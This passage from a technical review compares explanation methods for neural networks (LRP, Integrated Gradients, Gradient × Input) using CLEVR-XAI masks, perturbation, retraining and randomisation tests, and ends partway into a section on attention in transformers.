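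On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients and the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, although it was no better than simple edge filters on the rigid task with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output instead of the correct label because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". This only partly works, because PatternLocal still gives a score of zero to a feature that the model needs. It shows which features vary with the output, and these can differ from the features the model uses to produce it.

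### Masks drawn by experts

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, computed rank accuracy for eleven image classifiers, the largest of which was a vision transformer with about 303 million parameters. They used photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays, with masks that marked the animal or the diseased area. Their five attribution methods included Integrated Gradients but not Gradient × Input or LRP. In most comparisons, the heatmaps of smaller networks were as accurate as those of larger ones, or more accurate.

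They also introduced Dual-Polarity Precision, which rewards positive relevance inside the mask and negative relevance outside it. This avoids the loss of information in pooling, but its treatment of the background is questionable. If a network ignores the background, a faithful heatmap should give the background no relevance rather than negative relevance.

In some cases, the network predicted well but the precision of its heatmaps was close to zero. This may be partly because the masks are small. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the marked area covers 1.4% of the image on average, compared with 29.7% for the pets, so even a heatmap of random numbers would have a much lower rank accuracy on the X-rays. The network may also have relied on something outside the diseased area, or the attribution method may have failed to show what the network used. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that good predictions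 alone don't show that a network uses the marked area. Low heatmap scores don't show that it ignores that area either, unless separate evidence shows that the heatmaps are faithful.

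## How the three methods rank in controlled experiments

On CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, LRP puts the most relevance on the right object, Integrated Gradients comes second and Gradient × Input third. Osman and colleagues first reported this order in March 2020. Their Relation Network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored the heatmaps for the 39,027 correct answers against the Single Object mask. Arras and colleagues then expanded the study to include more methods and variants, as well as the complex questions. Both studies report each method's average score using the variant and pooling that worked best for it.

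| Method | Mass accuracy, first study | Mass accuracy, enlarged study | Rank accuracy, first study | Rank accuracy, enlarged study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The average mask covers only 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so chance is low. In the first study, mass accuracy was about 31 times chance for LRP, 26 times for Integrated Gradients and 11 times for Gradient × Input. Gradient × Input scored less than twice the 0.16 that a heatmap gets by marking all objects evenly.

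LRP gained 0.05 from the box-rule for pixels in the enlarged study, but even without that rule it stayed ahead of the best version of Integrated Gradients. Gradient × Input gained more, from a variant that squares the gradient before multiplying it by the pixel's value. The pooling then squares the product, so a pixel with twice the gradient of an equally bright one gets 16 times as much pooled relevance, compared with 4 times in the ordinary version. The figure of 0.43 comes from this much sharper variant, whose relevances no longer estimate leave-one-out scores.

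Two other popular methods provide a comparison. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. It had a mass accuracy of 0.58 and a rank accuracy of 0.53, level with Integrated Gradients on rank. Grad-CAM scored only 0.09 and 0.17. It weights each of the CNN's 24 final feature maps by the average gradient over that map, then adds the maps up. Arras and colleagues blame the averaging for its poor results. The feature maps are the same for every question about a picture, so the question can change the heatmap only through those 24 weights, which makes it hard to single out one object.

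The gradient alone had a mass accuracy of 0.49 and a rank accuracy of 0.34, slightly better than Gradient × Input, so multiplying by the pixel's value made the heatmaps a little worse on these images.

### Where the misplaced relevance falls

With the All Objects mask, mass accuracy on the simple questions is 0.97 for Integrated Gradients, 0.96 for LRP and 0.56 for Gradient × Input. Subtracting a method's Single Object score from its All Objects score gives the share of relevance that fell on the wrong objects. The share outside the All Objects mask fell on the background.

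| Method | Right object | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Integrated Gradients almost never marks the background, but it puts about a quarter of its relevance on objects the question does not ask about. Gradient × Input's main problem is that it marks the background. Of the relevance that each method puts on objects, LRP puts 89% on the right one, compared with about 77% for Gradient × Input and 73% for Integrated Gradients.

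The gap between Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input therefore comes mostly from how they treat the background. The best version of Integrated Gradients uses a grey image as its baseline, which removes most of the background's relevance. With a black baseline, its mass accuracy falls to 0.27. Averaging gradients along a path does not seem to have helped much with choosing between objects. LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients is better evidence about the methods themselves, because both kept relevance off the background and differed in which object they marked.

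### Complex questions

For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues used the variants and pooling that had worked best on the simple ones, without tuning the methods again, and applied them with all four kinds of mask. "Chance" in the table is the average share of the image that each mask covers.

| Mask | Chance | LRP, mass | Integrated Gradients, mass | Gradient × Input, mass | LRP, rank | Integrated Gradients, rank | Gradient × Input, rank |
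|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Unique First-non-empty | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Union | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All Objects | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The order is the same as before, except that Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher than LRP in mass accuracy when the mask contains everything but the background. Scores with the Unique mask are only slightly lower than those for single-object questions, although the Unique mask contains two objects on average.

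LRP's lead in mass accuracy shrinks from 0.15 with the Unique mask to 0.04 with the Union mask. This is only weak evidence that the objects Integrated Gradients marks outside the Unique mask are ones the network had to examine to reach the answer. About two thirds of the relevance it puts on objects outside the Unique mask falls on objects in the Union mask, but those objects also make up about 62% of the area of all objects outside the Unique mask. Integrated Gradients therefore spreads its misplaced relevance over the other objects roughly in proportion to their size. This calculation is rough because not every question has every mask, and the network need not follow the program's steps in any case.

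The complex questions are a partial check on the tuning. The methods' settings were fixed before anyone scored the methods on these questions, but both sets of questions use the same 10,000 images and the same network.

### Spread, confidence and object size

Integrated Gradients has an average mass accuracy of 0.71 on the simple questions, but its heatmaps are closer to a mixture of excellent and useless ones than to being all fairly good. The median is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so a minority of poor heatmaps pulls the mean down. LRP is more consistent, with a median of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Gradient × Input has a median of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard deviation would be only 0.29 if every score between 0 and 1 were equally likely, so the average is a very poor guide to how a single Gradient × Input heatmap will score.

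Two of the example heatmaps show how much the methods can differ on one picture. In both examples, the network was almost certain of its answer, "metal". For "What is the material of the large ball?", LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.80 and Gradient × Input 0.17. For "What is the large cyan ball made of?", the figures were 0.97, 0.96 and 0.07.

Arras and colleagues also scored two subsets of the correct answers. One contains answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999. The other contains answers to questions whose target object covers more than 1,000 pixels, which excludes small objects and most large ones that are far away or partly hidden. The table gives mass accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets, followed by rank accuracy.

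| Questions | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers, mass | 0.85 (0.17) | 0.71 (0.27) | 0.43 (0.34) |
| Very confident answers, mass | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.44 (0.34) |
| Objects over 1,000 pixels, mass | 0.91 (0.09) | 0.80 (0.24) | 0.77 (0.27) |
| All correct answers, rank | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Very confident answers, rank | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
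| Objects over 1,000 pixels, rank | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

When the network is very confident, LRP's average rises and its standard deviation falls by almost half. Arras and colleagues conclude that accuracy against the masks depends partly on the network. If the network is uncertain between two objects, a faithful heatmap should mark both. LRP's improvement fits this explanation, but Gradient × Input's results hardly change, so most of its errors must have some other cause, such as noisy gradients on the background.

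Object size affects Gradient × Input far more. On objects over 1,000 pixels, its mass accuracy rises from 0.43 to 0.77, close to that of Integrated Gradients. Larger masks also raise the score expected by chance, but it is still at most 0.12 for these objects, too low to explain the rise. The rise may be because each cell of the 7 × 7 grid summarises a patch of 31 × 31 pixels (961 in total). A small object, with 189 visible pixels on average, shares its patches with a lot of background, and the gradient passes back to all of it. An object of 1,000 pixels can fill most of a patch.

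LRP still led on these large objects, by 0.11 over Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy and by 0.08 in rank accuracy. But the poor overall result for Gradient × Input comes largely from small or partly hidden objects, so that result may not apply to pictures where the subject fills the frame.

### Finding two numbers in a sequence

CLEVR-XAI scores relevance only on the image's pixels. The closest controlled evidence about the Relation Network's LSTM, which reads the question, comes from an earlier study led by Leila Arras, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). It used arithmetic instead of language so that the correct relevances would be known exactly.

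Each step of the input sequence is a pair of numbers. At two random steps, the first slot holds a number used to calculate the answer. At every other step, the second slot holds a random number that has no effect on the correct answer. In one task the LSTM has to add the two numbers from the first slots, and in the other it has to subtract the later one from the earlier one. The LSTM has a single hidden unit, followed by a linear output without a bias. If those two numbers are 0.9 and then 0.6, the correct relevances are 0.9 and 0.6 for addition, and 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction.

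The study trained 50 networks for each task and tested them on 2,500 sequences. It measured the correlation between each relevance and the corresponding number, and the share of all relevance that fell on the two steps that mattered. A perfect method would have correlations of 1 for both numbers in addition, and 1 and −1 in subtraction.

| Method | Addition, correlations | Addition, share | Subtraction, correlations | Subtraction, share |
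|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP-half | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |

Gradient × Input and LRP-all are practically tied. LRP-all assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The other two LRP rules fail even at addition. Here, as on CLEVR, the choice of LRP rule matters more than the choice between LRP and another method.

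Leave-one-out does surprisingly badly at subtraction. The study suggests that this is because the networks always saw two numbers during training and could not handle an input with one of them set to zero. Leave-one-out scores therefore can't be assumed correct, even in a network with one hidden unit.

The good result for Gradient × Input is less impressive than it looks, because sums and differences are linear in the two numbers and the method is exact for linear functions. The task tests whether a method can handle an LSTM's gates but does not test how it handles saturation. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* therefore treats the task as a minimum requirement for a method before anyone trusts it on harder problems.

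The tie disappeared on a harder problem, sorting sentences from film reviews into five classes. In a test like the one by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the study deleted up to three words per sentence and scaled the effect on accuracy so that 0 is random deletion and 100 is deletion in order of leave-one-out scores. When the most relevant words were deleted from correctly classified sentences, LRP-all scored 97 and Gradient × Input 66. For misclassified sentences, the study deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class to see if accuracy improved, and LRP-all scored 49 and Gradient × Input 31. The network classified only 46.3% of full sentences correctly, so it may have had poor reasons for many of its answers.

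The study did not test Integrated Gradients. In two 2018 comparisons that it cites, Integrated Gradients did worse than contextual decomposition, a method specific to LSTMs (Murdoch and colleagues), and worse than LRP-all (Poerner and colleagues). Neither comparison shows how Integrated Gradients would do on the arithmetic tasks. The numbers the networks had to subtract were all at least 0.5, so a path from a zero baseline would begin with values absent from their training data.

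### One network, tuned methods

On CLEVR-XAI, LRP's scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 over 39,027 answers, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.001. LRP's lead of 0.14 over Integrated Gradients is far too large to be an accident of which questions the generator produced. But all the answers come from one trained network. Retraining it from different starting weights might change the gap, and the study doesn't measure by how much. Such differences can be large on the arithmetic tasks, which used 50 networks each. On the addition task, the share of relevance that LRP-half put on the right steps had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between networks.

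Tuning is a bigger concern. Arras and colleagues chose each method's variant by its score against the Single Object masks, and some methods had more variants than others. LRP had four ways of assigning two rules to the hidden layers, several rules for the pixels and the option of merging batch normalisation. Integrated Gradients had three baselines, and Gradient × Input had an ordinary and a squared gradient. Every method could also use any of ten kinds of pooling. With so many questions, luck is unlikely to explain which variants won.

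The order could easily be different, though, for users who have no masks to tune with. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and Gradient × Input with the ordinary gradient have nearly equal mass accuracies, 0.27 and 0.29. LRP produces very poor heatmaps when the ε-rule is used in every layer. The ranking therefore applies to well-chosen variants of the methods, and LRP's first place applies to the α1β0-rule in particular.

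Arras and colleagues defend tuning by saying they wanted to compare the methods thoroughly, and they list every setting they chose. There is also a reasonable defence of tuning LRP. Deep Taylor Decomposition had recommended the winning combination of the α1β0-rule and the box-rule before the study, so a user could have picked it without masks. No comparable theory pointed to a grey baseline for Integrated Gradients, although a user who knew that CLEVR's background is grey might have guessed it.

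The study also left out questions that involve counting or comparing numbers of objects. These made up about a third of the complex questions, and the network answered 72.2% to 93.0% of them correctly, depending on the type. A heatmap for a counting question would have to give relevance to every member of a group, so the study omits one of the harder tests a method could face.

Finally, Wojciech Samek, one of the authors, helped develop LRP, the method that won. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, traces LRP to a project by Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, and quotes Samek as being "extremely happy" that it was among the best methods. His involvement matters for the choices around the measurements, because people who know a method well will usually think of more ways to improve it than people who don't. It is no reason to doubt the measurements themselves.

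### The missing replication

The *CLEVR-XAI* questions, masks and code are public, so an outside group could check the ranking, but none appears to have published scores for all three methods against these masks. Sixt and Landgraf trained their own Relation Network on CLEVR but used it to test whether LRP's heatmaps change with the answer.

The canonisation study by Pahde and colleagues comes closest to a repeat. It used different software, but it came from the same laboratory, Samek co-wrote it, and it tested only forms of LRP. On the simple questions, it nearly reproduced LRP's scores. Rank accuracy was 0.70 instead of 0.72, and mass accuracy was 0.83 after merging batch normalisation, instead of 0.85.

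On the complex questions, LRP's rank accuracy with the Union mask was 0.54 before merging and 0.63 after, compared with 0.70 in the original study. Both new figures are below the 0.65 that Integrated Gradients reached in the original study. The two studies pooled the colour channels differently for this measure, but on the simple questions the choice of pooling hardly affected LRP's rank accuracy. The cause of the gap is unclear, and until someone finds it, LRP's lead in rank accuracy is less secure on complex questions than on simple ones.

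Tests on other data can't fill the gap either. Clark and colleagues compared LRP and Integrated Gradients on images of tetrominoes and found that no method was best on every task. But they generally kept each method's default settings, including a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, so they were testing versions of both methods that also did badly on CLEVR.

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) objects to CLEVR-XAI itself, because nobody knows whether its network answers by reasoning or by a shortcut. It proposes training two networks of the same design on grids of coloured shapes. For a question such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle, one network learns from grids that also contain red squares elsewhere, so it has to check their positions. The other learns from grids where every red square is left of the circle, so it can count all the red squares without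 checking positions. A faithful method should give the two networks different explanations. The paper reports that widely used methods fail to tell the networks apart, but its test was meant for methods that explain how pictures and words interact, not for ranking the three methods compared here.

Paired networks would make a good test of those three as well, because the difference between the networks is known in advance. The masks are less reliable than Belsare and colleagues claim. Any relevance on a red square to the right of the circle counts as an error because that square is not part of the answer, but a network that reasons properly has to examine the square to rule it out.

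## Perturbation, retraining and randomisation tests

Most pictures don't come with masks like those of CLEVR-XAI, so researchers usually test attribution methods by changing the picture, the training data or the network and checking whether the result fits the heatmap. Some of these tests agree with the CLEVR-XAI ranking and others contradict it.

### Pixel perturbation

Pixel perturbation extends leave-one-out scores to many pixels at a time. The tester ranks the pixels by relevance, replaces the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value, runs the same network again and records how far its score or accuracy falls. A faster fall indicates a better heatmap. Replacing random pixels provides a baseline for an uninformative heatmap. Arras and colleagues suggest a second comparison, using a brute-force search to find the pixels whose replacement causes the largest fall.

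In the first version of the CLEVR-XAI study, Osman and colleagues replaced up to 200 of the most relevant pixels with the mean colour. LRP did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input did poorly. The masks gave the same order, but this test doesn't depend on an assumption about which object the network should use. However, 200 pixels are only 1.2% of the image and less than half of an average target object, so the result applies only to the top of each ranking. The mean colour may also favour Integrated Gradients with a grey baseline, because that method compares the image with nearly the same colour.

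The test relies on a network responding to altered images much as it does to ordinary ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They replaced a random 90% of each image in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a constant colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

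Replacing 1.2% of a CLEVR image is a much milder change, though it can still put grey specks on a shiny ball. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tried to keep images more natural by blurring patches. Several versions of LRP again did substantially better than Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which they called Remove and Retrain:

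1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most relevant 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If a heatmap is good, networks retrained without its top pixels should have low accuracy, because they have lost the most useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs. They tested Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline and 25 steps, but not Gradient × Input or LRP. Removing the top pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar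 result on small photographs, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients were gone.

Arras and colleagues point out that this contradicts their results, and suspect that the procedure is too far removed from the original network and its task. Part of the conflict comes from the settings. A black baseline also did badly on CLEVR, though still far above chance. Squaring the relevances made Integrated Gradients slightly better than random in the retraining test too. Squaring changes the ranking only by moving strongly negative values up, so the original ranking probably placed strong evidence against the answer last.

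The larger difference is that retraining changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues defended retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is a disturbance that affects all the features, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues then took the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly damaged a linear model, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the removal reached the four informative features.

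However, the 12 features are suppressor variables, which a fitted linear model generally uses to subtract the disturbance from the other four. The original model used them, and its accuracy fell when they were removed. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. In this example, Remove and Retrain correctly shows that the dataset can be predicted without the 12 features, but it wrongly implies that the model the heatmap is supposed to explain didn't use them. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction, noting that perturbation measures one particular network, while retraining is more indicative of the key features of the dataset.

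The same thing could happen on CLEVR. Suppose a network recognises metal by a bright highlight, and a heatmap correctly marks the highlight. If the tester removes highlights from every image, new networks may learn to recognise metal by the reflections of nearby objects. Accuracy would then stay high, so the correct heatmap would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can make a good ranking score badly, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network.

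### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Even a large fall in accuracy can be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed this with two kinds of random removal that used no information about the network. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The accuracies after retraining on bird photographs were as follows.

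| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a larger missing part of the image, such as a head. Heatmaps that mark solid areas therefore do better on the test. To confirm this, Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps of several methods, including Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Blurring improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it can't add information about the network.

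This bias doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random pixels, which are also widely scattered. Perhaps the removed pixels trace an object's outline, and the new networks learn to use it. According to Song and colleagues, Rong and colleagues identified such leaks in 2022 and designed a variant of the test, ROAD, to reduce them. Blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the bias towards solid areas remained.

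### Weight randomisation

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and comparing the new heatmap with the original after each step. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

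Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, their heatmaps still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by relevance and ignored the signs, the ranking also stayed much the same. When they included the signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test for Integrated Gradients and also found a correlation near zero once the last layer was random.

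Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline. Neither factor depends on the network's weights. Both methods therefore pass randomisation tests that compare heatmaps with their signs, but a heatmap without signs can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing. Most of the pooling methods used on CLEVR remove the signs.

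Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested it on VGG-16, a large image classifier. Heatmaps from LRP's α1β0 rule stayed almost the same even when some convolutional layers had random weights. The basic form of LRP, which matches Gradient × Input in ReLU networks, did not have this problem.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, object first to how the test compares heatmaps. It often uses the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two heatmaps, the index multiplies a comparison of their averages by the factor

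$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C},$$

where cov is the covariance between the patches, var is a patch's variance and $C$ is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, and this factor is close to zero as long as the variances are large compared with $C$. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. The test can reward the noise in gradients as well as their dependence on the weights.

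The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap should keep that pixel's relevance near zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that in ResNet-34, a classifier with shortcuts past some of its layers, the scores for the different classes remained clearly correlated after they randomised a single layer, so a faithful heatmap should change only partly.

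These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They also weaken one of the apparent contradictions with CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests but was among the worst methods on CLEVR. Random numbers can pass these tests too, so passing is weak evidence of accuracy.

These objections don't fully explain the α1β0-rule's results, though. They give reasons to expect some similarity between heatmaps, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found nearly identical ones. The second objection also doesn't apply to their other experiment, which didn't change the weights. In that experiment, they compared the heatmap for a photograph's correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The similarity was very close to 1 for the α1β0-rule, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that passed.

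### Convergence to a single direction

The explanation of Sixt and colleagues starts from the fact that each LRP step is a matrix multiplication. Column $j$ of the matrix $Z$ contains the shares of neuron $j$'s relevance that go to the neurons below. With $L$ layers,

$$R_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R_{\text{answer}}.$$

Under the α1β0-rule no share is negative. Take two neurons in every layer and, for simplicity, the same matrix each time:

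$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one answer puts a relevance of 10 on the first neuron in the top layer and another answer puts it on the second.

| Layers passed | First answer | Second answer | Difference in first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 10 |
| 1 | (7, 3) | (4, 6) | 3 |
| 2 | (6.1, 3.9) | (5.2, 4.8) | 0.9 |
| 3 | (5.83, 4.17) | (5.56, 4.44) | 0.27 |

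By mixing the relevances, each layer shrinks the difference between the answers to 30% of its previous size. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank 1, so its columns all point in the same direction. The starting relevances can then change only the heatmap's overall size or sign. Sixt and colleagues proved this for long products of non-negative matrices that settle towards a limit, with exceptions such as a limit whose columns are orthogonal.

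Negative shares can prevent the convergence. If the columns of $Z$ are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), two layers turn (10, 0) into (25, −15) and (0, 10) into (−15, 25). Each result still sums to 10, but the two results are further apart than the vectors they started from. The individual values also grow in magnitude, which is why the ε-rule keeps the information but adds noise.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by putting two sets of random relevances on the final layer, propagating both down and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point the same way. For the α1β0-rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients avoid this convergence because they use ordinary gradients.

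*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory with milder assumptions that covers both LRP and methods such as Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative numbers. It tries to explain why such methods are insensitive to changes in the weights yet do well in tests that cover up parts of the image.

### Whether accurate masks answer the charge

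Arras and colleagues reply that LRP's heatmaps on CLEVR match the target objects well, and better when the network is more confident. They suggest that convergence may matter mainly in networks with very many layers. They saw no sign that convergence made LRP worse than the gradient methods in their own network, which they count as having 12 layers.

The argument from depth is weak because Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence with half as many layers. The Relation Network's classifier and pair MLP also consist of seven fully connected layers, the type in which convergence is fastest. Convolutions converge more slowly because each one mixes only nearby positions.

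The masks are not conclusive either. In Sixt and Landgraf's test, the α1β0 heatmap moved with the question but did not visibly change with the answer. This can happen even with complete convergence, because the matrices depend on the neurons' values, so a different question can lead to a different direction.

LRP's high mask accuracy refutes the stronger claim that such heatmaps are useless. They show which object the lower and middle layers select, and on CLEVR they do so better than the gradient methods. It is unclear whether the upper layers contribute to that accuracy. One could test this by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones and scoring the heatmaps again. If the accuracy stayed near 0.85, the masks would be measuring almost entirely what the layers below the classifier select.

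### Manipulated inputs

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the image, with the aim of choosing the heatmap. If $h$ is the heatmap, $g$ the network's output and $h^t$ the target heatmap, they looked for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

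The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two. In one example, a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a dog made its heatmap resemble that of a cat.

They ran this attack on 100 images for each method, using VGG-16. All three methods were vulnerable, including LRP with the rule combination that did best on CLEVR. The predicted class never changed. The attack needs no change to the network's biases, unlike the input shift of Kindermans and colleagues.

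The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how this is possible. The score is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Between these points, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both move all the relevance from the first feature to the second. The points with a score of 1 form a line with a sharp corner at (1, 1), and the gradient is perpendicular to the line on either side of the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the more sharply a surface of constant score can bend, the more the gradient heatmap can change over a given distance along it.

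Their remedy is to round off the corners by replacing each ReLU with the smooth function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$$

when computing the heatmap. A smaller $\beta$ makes the curve smoother. This recovered the original heatmaps and made new attacks harder, but the result explains a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network itself.

A manipulated heatmap can still be faithful. In the example, the gradient differs between the two points, and the heatmap correctly reflects this difference. The experiment shows that two images with the same answer can have very different heatmaps, which matters if someone has a reason to tamper with the image. It doesn't measure how often this happens by accident, or which method is most accurate on ordinary images.

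### Why the tests disagree

Two hypothetical methods show how much a method's evaluation depends on the test. One is the program described earlier, which ignores the network and colours in the object a CLEVR question asks about. The other returns new random numbers each time it runs.

| Test | Colouring in the object | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth masks | Perfect | Chance level |
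| Pixel perturbation | Good, if the network uses that object | Poor |
| Remove and Retrain | Good for colour and material, which an outline doesn't reveal | Same as random removal |
| Weight randomisation | Fails, because the heatmap never changes | Passes |
| Small changes to the image | Stable | Unstable |

Neither method explains the network, but each does well on at least one test. Masks measure whether relevance falls in the expected place, and perturbation measures whether the network's output changes when the marked pixels are removed. Retraining measures whether other networks can still perform well without those pixels, and randomisation measures whether the heatmap depends on the weights. A real method can also do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

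Like the first method, the α1β0-rule locates objects well but depends little on the upper layers. Gradient × Input has some of the second method's noise, so it does worse on the masks but better in the randomisation test.

The experiments also used different networks and versions of the methods. Hooker and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with a baseline that did badly on CLEVR. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested LRP, so their retraining results can't show whether it should rank first. The evidence that the α1β0-rule loses information about the answer is more direct, because Sixt and Landgraf found the same effect on a Relation Network trained on CLEVR.

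## Transformers and language models

The CLEVR results come from a convolutional network and an LSTM, but most question-answering systems today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, an attention block updates these numbers using information from other tokens, and an MLP then updates each token's numbers separately. Residual connections add each block's output to its input, and normalisation keeps the numbers at a steady scale. The ε-rule handles the weighted sums in these layers, but attention and normalisation need separate rules.

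### What attention does to relevance

Attention gives every token a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of its current numbers. Written as matrices with one row per token, the computation is

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns each token's scores $Z$ into weights that add up to 1, and the output $O$ is a weighted average of the values. The values supply the content, while the queries and keys determine which tokens it comes from.

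Suppose each query, key and value is a single number. A token with a query of 1 attends to two tokens, one with a key of 2.2 and a value of 2, the other with a key of 0 and a value of 5. The scores are 2.2 and 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. In the table, the query, keys and values are the inputs, and Integrated Gradients uses a zero baseline.

| Method | Values | Query and keys | Total |
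|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2.30 | −1.19 | 1.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.02 | −0.72 | 2.30 |
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| LRP, equal split | 1.15 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

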